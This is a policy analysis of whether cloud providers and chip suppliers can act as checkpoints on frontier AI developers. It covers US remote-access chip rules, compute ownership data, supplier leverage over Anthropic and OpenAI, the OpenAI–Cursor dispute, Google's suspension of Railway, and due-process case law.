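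Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the rule was still a draft when Lu wrote about it in autumn 2025, and the department seems not to have finalised it since. A know-your-customer bill introduced in January 2026 would make identity checks law, so they would no longer depend on a president's order.

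The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over foreigners' remote access to restricted chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. The Act would not itself make providers identify or report anyone. But if the department used this power to require licences, providers would have to refuse customers who lacked one, so they would need to know who their customers were.

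Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. This could help a provider that suspects a customer but has promised to keep that customer's information confidential. The provider would still decide whether to report, even though it earns money from the customer it suspects.

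In November the Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the department considers public comments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The rule is meant to stop companies that cannot buy advanced American chips from renting them in third countries.

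According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

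Formally, the rule controls the chips, not their rental. That makes it easier to defend than the June order against Anthropic, because chips physically cross a border and the department doesn't have to argue that using software remotely is an export. In practice, the rule gives a data centre in a country such as Malaysia a strong reason to trace its customers' owners, measure how much compute they use and turn some of them away. The ownership test resembles the one Anthropic adopted in 2025, and an operator can apply it without knowing anything about the model a customer is training.

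| Measure | What it asks of cloud companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Identify all foreign customers; report their large training runs; restrict service if the department orders it | Apparently never finalised; the order behind the reports is gone |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing directly; the department could require licences, and so refusals | Passed the House; apparently no vote in the Senate |
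| Cloud Security Act | Reporting, if the company chooses | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | Refuse "significant" compute to Chinese and some other foreign companies, unless the chips are licensed | In force, according to Morrison Foerster |

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). None of the four measures in the table would make a cloud company check whether an American developer was training its models safely, which is a large part of what Heim and colleagues intended.

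### Customers who leave, and developers who never rented

Egan and Heim expect that if American providers asked intrusive questions and foreign ones didn't, customers who value privacy would move abroad, along with those who have something to hide. This would be a problem for the November rule only if Chinese companies found equally good chips elsewhere, since the rule is meant to turn them away. But a safety rule would fail if a developer moved, because it would train the same model where the US government could not see it.

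European customers have particular reason to worry, as the dispute over the International Criminal Court's email showed. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. They also recommend an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that want to attract data centres might prefer to stay out of it, much as some have used low taxes to draw companies.

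The United States and its allies could bring such countries in by selling advanced chips only to those that adopt the rules. The November rule already uses chips as leverage, although its condition concerns customers' nationality, not the safety of their models. It also introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. This may help American cloud companies keep customers who would otherwise move to a local rival. The leverage lasts only as long as the best chips come from the United States and its allies, and Heim and colleagues warn that using it could damage the American chip industry.

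Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a developer with its own data centres, so that it could not avoid them by calling its compute internal. But the company would then be verifying its own declarations and deciding whether to cut itself off. Heim and colleagues accept that this weakens the scheme, and propose direct inspections by the regulator and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest a registry of who owns advanced chips, so that a regulator would at least know where a large training run was possible.

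Some cases fall in between because the cloud company owns shares in the developer it serves, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues fear that such partners could agree to file false reports, and they consider using antitrust law to limit the closest ties. Amazon reportedly warned the government about Fable 5, but if it had kept quiet, a regulator that relied on it for information could not have known.

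## Whether control of compute gives power over AI developers

AWS could drop Parler at little cost to itself, and Parler took five weeks to find another host. Heim and colleagues' proposal depends on cloud companies having similar power over the largest AI developers. A provider has that power only if it supplies much of a developer's compute, the developer can't quickly replace that compute, and the provider can afford to lose the customer.

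### Cloud revenue and AI chips

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. AWS took 26% of this, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures published in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each and SpaceX had 3%. The three leaders' combined share hardly changed over the year, because Google gained the three percentage points that AWS lost.

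Competition authorities are worried about this concentration. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It attributed this to the fees charged for moving data out, technical differences between clouds and Microsoft's software licensing, and recommended investigating both companies under its new powers over digital markets. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties of fair dealing on very large platforms. Neither service met the law's usual size thresholds.

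These shares cover the whole cloud market, including company databases, file storage and shopping websites, so they are a poor guide to who could stop a large training run. Oracle has only 4% of cloud revenue and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, has 2%, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists both among OpenAI's main suppliers. Meta has no cloud business, yet it is one of the largest owners of AI chips. Synergy counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, presumably because it sells access to Claude, but Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses.

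Epoch AI, a research group, measures AI compute more directly, by converting every type of chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. It calculated from chip sales and company disclosures that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs, which it designs itself.

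A cloud provider may own many chips but have few free to rent out. Google divides its chips between its own AI lab, Google DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers. Even the chips meant for cloud customers may already be rented or be spread over too many sites for a large training run.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

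| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
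| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The three labs with parent companies account for about 3.2 million of the table's 6.1 million total. Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave, but outside providers mostly could not cut these labs off. A rule that relied on cloud companies threatening to cut off their customers would miss about half of the compute in the table. It would reach OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute.

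These two could look for compute elsewhere, because leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). But other customers use much of the rest, so a developer that lost its chips would have to outbid them or wait for new data centres.

### What a cut-off costs each side

A provider's threat to cut off a customer is credible if the provider could withstand the resulting losses and the customer could not. The customer's loss depends on how much of its compute comes from the provider and how long it would take to replace. The provider would lose revenue until it found another customer for that capacity, and any shares it owns in the customer would lose some of their value.

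The following example uses illustrative numbers to compare a large developer that has several suppliers with a start-up that has one. Chips rent for $2 an hour, and the large developer's biggest supplier owns 10% of the developer.

| | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 1,200,000 | 4,000 |
| Chips from the supplier that cuts it off | 540,000 (45%) | 4,000 (100%) |
| Replacement | 60,000 a month for nine months | None for two months, then all 4,000 |
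| Average loss of compute until replaced | 22.5% | 100% |
| Supplier's lost rent | $788 million, if the chips stand idle for a month | $2.7 million, if they stand idle for two weeks |
| Supplier's loss on its shares | $9 billion, if a $900 billion developer loses a tenth of its value | None |

The start-up has to stop work for two months and may run out of money before it can resume. Its supplier loses a trivial amount, so the start-up should take a threat seriously. The large developer starts with a 45% shortfall in compute, which shrinks as replacements arrive and averages 22.5% over the nine months. It would have to ration its service to paying customers, postpone experiments or do some of each.

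The large developer would probably not have to abandon its most important training run. Heim and colleagues' example of a run large enough to report used 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The developer would still have 660,000 chips and could give its most important run priority, provided one of its other suppliers had enough of them in one place. Newer models may need several times as many chips as the example, but even a run five times that size would use only 300,000.

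If the supplier cut the developer off, it would lose far more on its shares in the developer than in rent. Without the shares, the cut-off would look much cheaper, especially during a shortage, when other customers are waiting for the chips. A shortage also strengthens the supplier's threat because the developer would need longer to replace the lost compute.

Suppliers therefore have the most power over small developers, which matter least to a safety regulator. The start-up's 4,000 chips, running at 40% of full speed, would take about two years to reach President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A start-up could still build something dangerous with less compute, for example by specialising in biology. But a developer competing to build the most capable model will normally be big enough to have several suppliers.

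The example leaves out a cheaper measure, which is to refuse the developer additional chips. Leading developers expand so quickly that this could hurt them badly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If its suppliers had frozen its capacity for that year, it would have finished with less than a quarter of the compute it actually had. The suppliers would have kept their existing rent, and OpenAI's customers would not have lost a service they were using. One supplier acting alone would achieve much less, because OpenAI could place its next order elsewhere.

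Suppliers could stop a large developer if they all cut it off together, as one supplier can stop a start-up. But agreeing to do this would be legally risky, because an agreement between competitors to refuse a customer might violate the Sherman Act, the antitrust law that Parler invoked against AWS. A government could instead require all of them by law to cut the developer off. Most of the power to stop a large developer would then come from the government's ability to make every supplier act at once.

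### Anthropic and its suppliers

Real contracts are more complicated than the example, and Anthropic's are among the better documented. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview with the investment research firm's analysts, notes that Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it more room for error than a smaller lab. The analysts also distinguish capacity a developer has contracted for from capacity that already has permits and power. Only the second kind would immediately help a developer that lost a supplier.

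Amazon has a lot to lose from a break with Anthropic. In April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. That averages more than $10 billion a year, or about 5% of AWS's annual revenue at its current rate. AWS could survive losing that revenue, but a break would also damage Amazon's investment and force it to find new customers for data centres filled with its own Trainium chips, which many AI developers have never used.

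Anthropic's use of Trainium chips also ties it to Amazon. Software tuned for Trainium doesn't run on Google's TPUs or Nvidia's chips without changes, so moving to another supplier takes engineering work as well as spare capacity. Anthropic already uses more than one kind of chip, so it would find the move easier than a developer that had used only one.

SpaceX may depend on Anthropic even more. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and now rents out some of its data centres. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter on Anthropic's finances, cites SpaceX's prospectus as showing that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters until May 2029, or $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's 3% share of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026 was worth about $5 billion. Anthropic therefore brought in roughly three quarters of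 SpaceX's cloud revenue, if it was already paying the full rate and Synergy counted those payments. Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, also describes Anthropic as the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business.

Anthropic's payment commitments make it vulnerable to a cutoff. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed multi-billion-dollar commitments to cloud companies, while its customers could leave at any time. A supplier that cut off the machines running Claude could therefore do damage out of proportion to the number of chips involved. Customers who got slow answers might switch to a competitor within days, and Anthropic would lose revenue it needs to pay its other suppliers.

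These relationships make cloud companies unreliable judges of the developers they serve. Amazon has reason to overlook a violation by Anthropic because it has invested in the company, but also to exaggerate one because it develops its own models. Amazon reportedly warned the government about Fable 5 despite its investment. Epoch AI points out that Google, Meta and Microsoft, like Amazon, have internal teams working on large AI models. SpaceX rents machines to Anthropic and also develops Grok, a direct competitor to Claude.

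### Can a supplier withdraw compute on safety grounds?

A cloud provider that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would ideally have a contract clause that sets out what danger justifies a cut-off, who decides whether that danger exists, and how much of the customer's work the provider may stop. AWS's public terms contain no such clause for customers who train models on rented machines. AWS could suspend a developer over a "security risk", and a model with strong hacking skills might count as one. But that clause fits a hacked or misbehaving machine much better than a model whose danger is only predicted, and a developer would have good grounds to contest the broader reading.

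The largest developers' contracts may contain more detail, but outsiders rarely see them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google's and Amazon's agreements with Anthropic are the two largest, but the suppliers' filings include them only in broader totals. Without the public knowing, either agreement could contain a safety clause, or a promise never to suspend service like the one Amazon and Google reportedly gave Israel under Project Nimbus.

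The reported terms of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX include no safety clause, but either side can cancel. If that right is as broad as the description suggests, SpaceX could withdraw the compute over a safety concern without having to prove anything. It could also withdraw it because Claude was outselling Grok, and Anthropic might never learn the real reason. If the contract requires notice, cancellation is also poorly suited to an emergency, because the developer could finish a training run during the notice period.

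A narrow clause would serve a regulator better than a general right to cancel. For example, it could let the supplier pause one cluster for a week if a named outside laboratory found that a model had failed a particular test, and bar the supplier from charging rent during the pause. This would make it harder for the supplier to disguise a commercial decision as a safety measure. A developer with several suppliers competing for its business has little reason to agree to such a clause, so a legislature would probably have to require it in every large contract.

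### Nvidia's approved customers

Counting suppliers also overstates a developer's independence if the suppliers all depend on the same company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Strikes $35 Billion Cloud Deal as Nvidia Deepens AI Infrastructure Role* (1 September 2026) described Anthropic's agreement to rent capacity in Texas from Lambda, a smaller cloud provider. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Nvidia supplies the chips for the project, has invested in Lambda and holds the lease on the data centre. Lambda is an additional supplier for Anthropic, but Nvidia has a say in the arrangement through each of these roles.

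That summer Nvidia had reportedly tried to decide which customers some cloud companies could serve. On 1 July it launched a financing programme for cloud companies that can't afford to buy large numbers of chips outright. Nvidia said it supports the cloud company's credit and receives a share of the cloud revenue on top of the price of the chips. It also guarantees to rent capacity that the cloud company can't fill. The first two partners were Sharon AI, an Australian company that planned to install up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus, which planned up to 170,000 at a site in Indonesia.

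On 27 August the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) summarises the report. According to the report, Nvidia had restricted which companies could lease the chips, and it preferred cloud partners to divide their capacity among several smaller AI firms instead of renting it to one big customer. Some partners found these conditions more restrictive than they had expected. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes the reported restriction as a requirement to lease only to customers Nvidia had approved.

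Nvidia had ordinary commercial reasons to care who the tenants were. It had promised to rent any empty capacity, so it could face a large bill if a partner relied on one customer and that customer left. Small customers are also less likely to design their own chips than large companies like Google and Amazon, which already have.

According to the Journal, Nvidia employees warned that the structure might attract antitrust scrutiny, and questioned how far Nvidia could dictate the way its customers ran their businesses. A company that dominates the supply of AI chips could use an approval list to reward AI firms that buy only from it, or to protect those it has invested in. The Next Web puts the stakes Nvidia took in AI companies during 2026 at more than $40 billion. There is no report that Nvidia used the list for either purpose, and no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme by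 late August.

Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the new business model was "still in place" and continued to evolve because of high demand. This doesn't contradict the Journal, which had reported a halt to some transactions, not the end of the programme. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson also didn't respond to the reported restrictions on customers.

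If the report is right, a chip supplier can influence who gets compute before a cloud company meets the customer. Such a list could in principle enforce a safety rule, such as by excluding developers that had not passed an inspection. It would cover many smaller providers at once, making it harder for a developer to split a training run between them. But Nvidia had this power only over partners that needed its money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for chips themselves, and they supply most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A condition on financing would again affect mainly smaller companies, unless Nvidia or a government applied it to every chip sale.

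### OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceX

Even when a rule is clear and a customer has broken it, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a supplier is enforcing its terms or hurting a rival. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor in 2026 had elements of both. That decision concerned access to models rather than rented chips, but a cloud company that competes with its customers would face the same suspicion.

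Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI. Its users could choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI, which sells a competing product, Codex. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that the purpose was to compete with Codex and the coding tools of Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract on 12 November. It wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling OpenAI's models to train its own.

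The procedure was considerate compared with the cases so far. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, published its reasons, and kept existing models available in the meantime. Developers could have continued afterwards by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paying the standard price. But OpenAI refused from the start to supply its next model, Astra.

Several facts support OpenAI's explanation. Musk's admission is much better evidence of a breach than most suppliers ever have. The risk was also specific, because SpaceX was training models with Cursor and would be able to collect large numbers of answers from OpenAI's models through Cursor. OpenAI's contract let it cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners, so the timing need not have been retaliation for the purchase.

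But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule in nearly four years as a customer. It acted on what Cursor's new owner might do, based on what the owner's other companies had done. OpenAI also stood to gain from the withdrawal. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that it turned model access into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. OpenAI and Musk had also spent much of the year in court, and Musk lost his lawsuit against the company in May.

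The threat may not have been very powerful. According to *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (Hart, 2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and a small share of traffic can include the most valuable customers. Still, Cursor already offered other companies' models and Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI division. As with compute, a supplier's power depends on its share of supply and how easily it can be replaced, so OpenAI had little power over Cursor as long as users were happy with the alternatives. Withholding Astra, its newest model, probably gave OpenAI more bargaining power than withdrawing its older models, since users could not get Astra from any other developer.

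OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies.

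This outcome fits the enforcement explanation fairly well. OpenAI got some safeguards against distillation. It also relented quickly and supplied a rival to Codex with its best model, which would be surprising if it had mainly wanted to weaken that rival. But the companies did not publish the new protections, and OpenAI may also have obtained a better price or concluded that it was losing business. A better test would be how OpenAI treats a customer with a similar record that doesn't compete with it, but no such case is public.

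If a cloud company acted against an AI developer, its motives would be even harder to judge. OpenAI could cite an admission made under oath, but a supplier that stopped a training run because it expected danger would have to rely on a technical judgement, and might itself sell a competing model.

### Rules for customers who leave

The EU's Data Act makes it easier for a customer to leave a cloud provider. Under its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, a provider may not require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to move. The provider then normally has 30 days to help transfer the customer's data and must keep the service running during the move. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching, including for moving the data out.

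These rules would have done little for Cursor. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they protect customers who choose to leave a provider, not those the provider drops. A business that receives a 30-day termination notice from AWS can use the help with moving its data, but the Data Act does not require AWS to keep it as a customer.

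Easier switching also reduces a provider's hold over its customers. Competition authorities want this because customers who can leave get better prices. A safety regulator that relied on cloud companies to discipline AI developers would want providers to keep that hold, at least over the few developers it was watching. A developer that disliked its current provider's questions about its training runs could use its right to switch and move, with that provider's help, to a provider that asked fewer questions.

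For a frontier developer, though, fees and notice periods are minor obstacles compared with finding enough available chips, and the Data Act doesn't help with that.

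## A mistaken suspension, and what procedure a customer is owed

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice and published its reasons. According to Railway, which hosts software for other developers, Google Cloud did neither when it suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026. The suspension seems to have been a mistake. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google. Railway has about three million users, and for part of that night nobody could reach any of the software it hosted for them.

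### Nine minutes and eight hours

According to Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026), Railway's own account of the outage, Google automatically suspended the company at 22:20 UTC, and Railway regained access at 22:29. The suspension may have started earlier, because their timeline also shows that Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 and that staff traced them to a suspension at 22:19.

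At 22:29 Railway got back little more than its login. The suspension had stopped its rented machines and cut off their disks and network, and reinstating the account did not reverse this. The parts came back one at a time:

- **23:54:** The last of the disks is available again.
- **01:30:** The machines begin to start.
- **01:38:** The network carries visitors' traffic again.
- **02:47:** GitHub, a code-storage site that many of Railway's users log in through, limits Railway's requests because too many are arriving at once.
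- **04:00:** Railway's control panel and login work again.
- **06:14:** Railway stops repairs and starts monitoring.

A database can't run without the disk that holds it, and visitors can't reach a running machine without a network. Railway also held back new software releases so that the backlog would not overload the recovering system. The outage therefore lasted about 50 times as long as the official suspension.

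Many of Railway's customers had their software on AWS or Railway's own hardware rather than on Google's machines, and that software kept running. But a visitor's request first reaches machines called edge proxies, which look up where a customer's software is and pass the request on. The proxies got this information from a program on Google's machines and kept a temporary copy. When the copies began to expire at 22:35, the proxies could no longer find software that was still running, so visitors got an error page. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reported that customers also could not fetch their backups, because the control panel was down.

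Railway took full responsibility for this design. It had spread its databases across several data centres, which protects against a fire or power failure in one of them but not against losing the account that controls them all.

### What Google told Railway

Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google restricted many accounts at once and did not contact customers individually beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reported instead that Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that they might lose access. Both reports could be true if the warnings went to other customers, or to an address that nobody at Railway was reading.

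It is also unclear how quickly Google responded that night. According to Railway's timeline, its account manager at Google was involved by 22:22. But Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, said that Google's support team took an hour to engage and that Railway's contacts there were "confused" (Sharwood, 2026, *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*). Perhaps the account manager responded before the support team did.

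Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ's article appeared. Saraceno guessed that Railway had triggered an enforcement rule. This is plausible because Railway runs its users' code inside its own account, so Google's system might have flagged Railway if one of those users had been mining cryptocurrency. Nobody has published evidence of this, and Railway maintains that the suspension was incorrect.

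Google Cloud's public terms say Google will notify a customer who violates the acceptable use policy and allow 24 hours for a correction, but they also let Google skip the 24 hours for any violation, much as AWS could skip Parler's 30 days. The next clause allows Google to suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a list of restrictions, one of which prohibits violating the acceptable use policy. Google has to give reasons only if the customer asks.

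The clause gives a wrongly suspended customer an argument, because it applies when the customer "is in breach", not when Google believes it is. If neither Railway nor its users had broken the terms, Google would have needed another ground, such as a reasonable belief that it had to protect its services. Outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the contract without knowing its reasons, and a customer of Railway's size may have negotiated different terms.

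A smaller customer had a worse experience. Andrew Ayer's company, SSLMate, helps businesses manage the certificates that secure their websites. Ayer wrote in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (agwa.name, 2025) that Google had suspended the company's account once in 2024 and twice in autumn 2025, without notice, and had never explained why. In 2024 Google told him to write from the email address on the account, then rejected his message because it had disabled that address. In 2025 he appealed on a Friday, and on Sunday he received an automated message saying the suspension now covered everything. Google restored access on Monday, after his post reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News.

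Publicity also seems to have helped Noah Dunnagan, whose personal Google account Google suspended on 28 November 2026. El Khyat reported in *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out* (2026) that he is, by coincidence, an engineer at Railway. Millions of people saw his complaint, someone at Google DeepMind promised to fix the problem, and he had the account back within a day. Google admitted its mistake and compared its checks to a bank's monitoring for fraud. Sharma pointed out in *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) that most people in his position have only the appeal form.

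### Seven elements of a fair procedure

These three mistakes suggest what a customer needs:

- a published rule, so that it knows what to avoid,
- notice, early enough to prepare or put things right,
- reasons specific enough to check,
- a chance to answer before the decision,
- a penalty in proportion to the breach, which affects as few other people as possible,
- an appeal to somebody independent of the company,
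- repair of errors, which includes getting the service running again and paying for losses.

A chance to answer would have helped Railway most. A phone call to Railway, which pays $2 million a month, would have taken Google little effort and might have revealed the mistake. An independent appeal would have been too slow for Railway, but it could have helped SSLMate, which waited all weekend. Being told the reasons would also have helped SSLMate, which could not prevent a third suspension without knowing what had caused the first two.

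Whether a suspension is proportionate depends partly on how the provider builds its systems. Google told worried developers in November that people who misuse its AI products normally get a warning and then lose access only to that product. But in *Urgent* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained of being locked out of an entire Google Cloud account in March after an automated flag on one AI project. No one has confirmed the complaint, though SSLMate's experience makes it easier to believe.

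Repair is the weakest of the seven in cloud contracts. Google's standard terms cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees, or about $24 million for a customer that spends $2 million a month. The terms also exclude lost revenue and goodwill, which would make up most of the losses for a company like Railway. At least one Railway customer moved to Microsoft's cloud the next day.

The table applies these elements to the cases in earlier sections. It combines independent appeal and repair, because few of the customers got either.

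| Customer | Published rule | Notice | Reasons | Chance to answer | Extent | Independent appeal and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Yes | None mentioned | Public statement | None mentioned | Whole site | None |
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Only Cloudflare's "sole discretion" | None mentioned | Published, but tied to no rule | None mentioned | Whole site | None |
| Parler, 2021 | Yes | About 31 hours | Detailed | Calls with AWS | Whole account | A court, afterwards; it refused to restore service |
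| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | A new policy pointed the other way | None, according to its owner | Published | None, according to its owner | Whole site | None |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Yes, but vague | Weeks of public review | Brief summary | Yes, perhaps only afterwards | Some storage and AI services | None known |
| Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Sanctions | None known | Email and Teams | Service returned before a court ruled |
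| State-linked AI accounts, 2024–26 | Yes | None | General; most evidence withheld | Only on appeal | Whole account | The company reviews its own decision |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (government order) | None that clearly covered remote use | 90 minutes, reportedly | A disputed technical finding | Very little | Foreign users in law, everyone in practice | Courts, in principle; the government later relented |
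| Cursor, 2026 | Yes | 76 days | Published | Talks during the notice period | Newest model at once, the rest later | None; a new agreement replaced the cut-off |
| Railway, 2026 | Yes | None, according to Railway | None public | None | Whole account | Access back in minutes, service in hours |

No customer in the table got a decision from an independent body before being cut off. Providers more commonly gave reasons, often because the press was asking for them.

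The Israeli defence ministry and Cursor got the best treatment from a private supplier. Both had bargaining power, and neither supplier claimed an emergency that left no time for talks. Kiwi Farms had no bargaining power and, according to Cloudflare, was an immediate danger to life, so Cloudflare's speed is easier to defend. Railway was a valuable customer and nobody has described it as dangerous, but an automated system made the decision, and Railway's value helped it only afterwards.

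### When the Constitution applies

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. A company acting alone doesn't owe its customers due process. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in two cases about utilities. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private company had cut off a Pennsylvania woman's electricity without a hearing. The state regulated the company closely and had arguably given it a monopoly, but the Court held that the cut-off was still the company's own act, so the Constitution did not require a hearing. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the city owned the utility, and the Court held that before disconnecting customers, it had to tell them how to dispute a bill.

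The Constitution therefore doesn't apply to a cloud company just because the company is large or its customers depend on it. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court listed exceptions, including when a government compels a company to take a particular action and when the two act jointly. If Congress ordered cloud companies to drop any developer that failed a safety test, the developer could demand due process from the government over that decision, but it probably could not if Congress merely permitted companies to drop such developers.

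When a government does make the decision, the amount of process it owes varies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing the safeguard. Judge Lin, for example, said the AI developer Anthropic was owed notice and a chance to reply.

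Officials can also violate the Constitution by getting a company to do what they may not do themselves. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the listed publications. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but a distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's pressure was unconstitutional censorship. The books' publishers had brought the case, so someone cut off by a supplier can challenge official pressure on that supplier.

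In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may still try to persuade a company. To decide whether an official went further and coerced it, judges look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, so even a customer that proves coercion may get no money.

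By these tests, WikiLeaks would have had a weak case over the call from Senator Lieberman's staff. Lieberman could hold hearings but could not fine Amazon, and by his account, before Amazon acted, his staff had only asked for an explanation. Hegseth's post about Anthropic would support a much stronger case, because his department had contracts with the companies he addressed and he told them to stop all business with Anthropic.

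Customers often struggle to prove that the government caused a suspension. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to officials' contacts with social networks because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the networks' own policies, would cause them future harm. A cloud company can nearly always cite its own terms as the reason for a suspension, such as the clause that lets AWS act on a government's request.

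These precedents also concern speech, so a developer that lost compute because an official disliked its training run would first have to persuade a court that training a model is expression, or else rely on due process.

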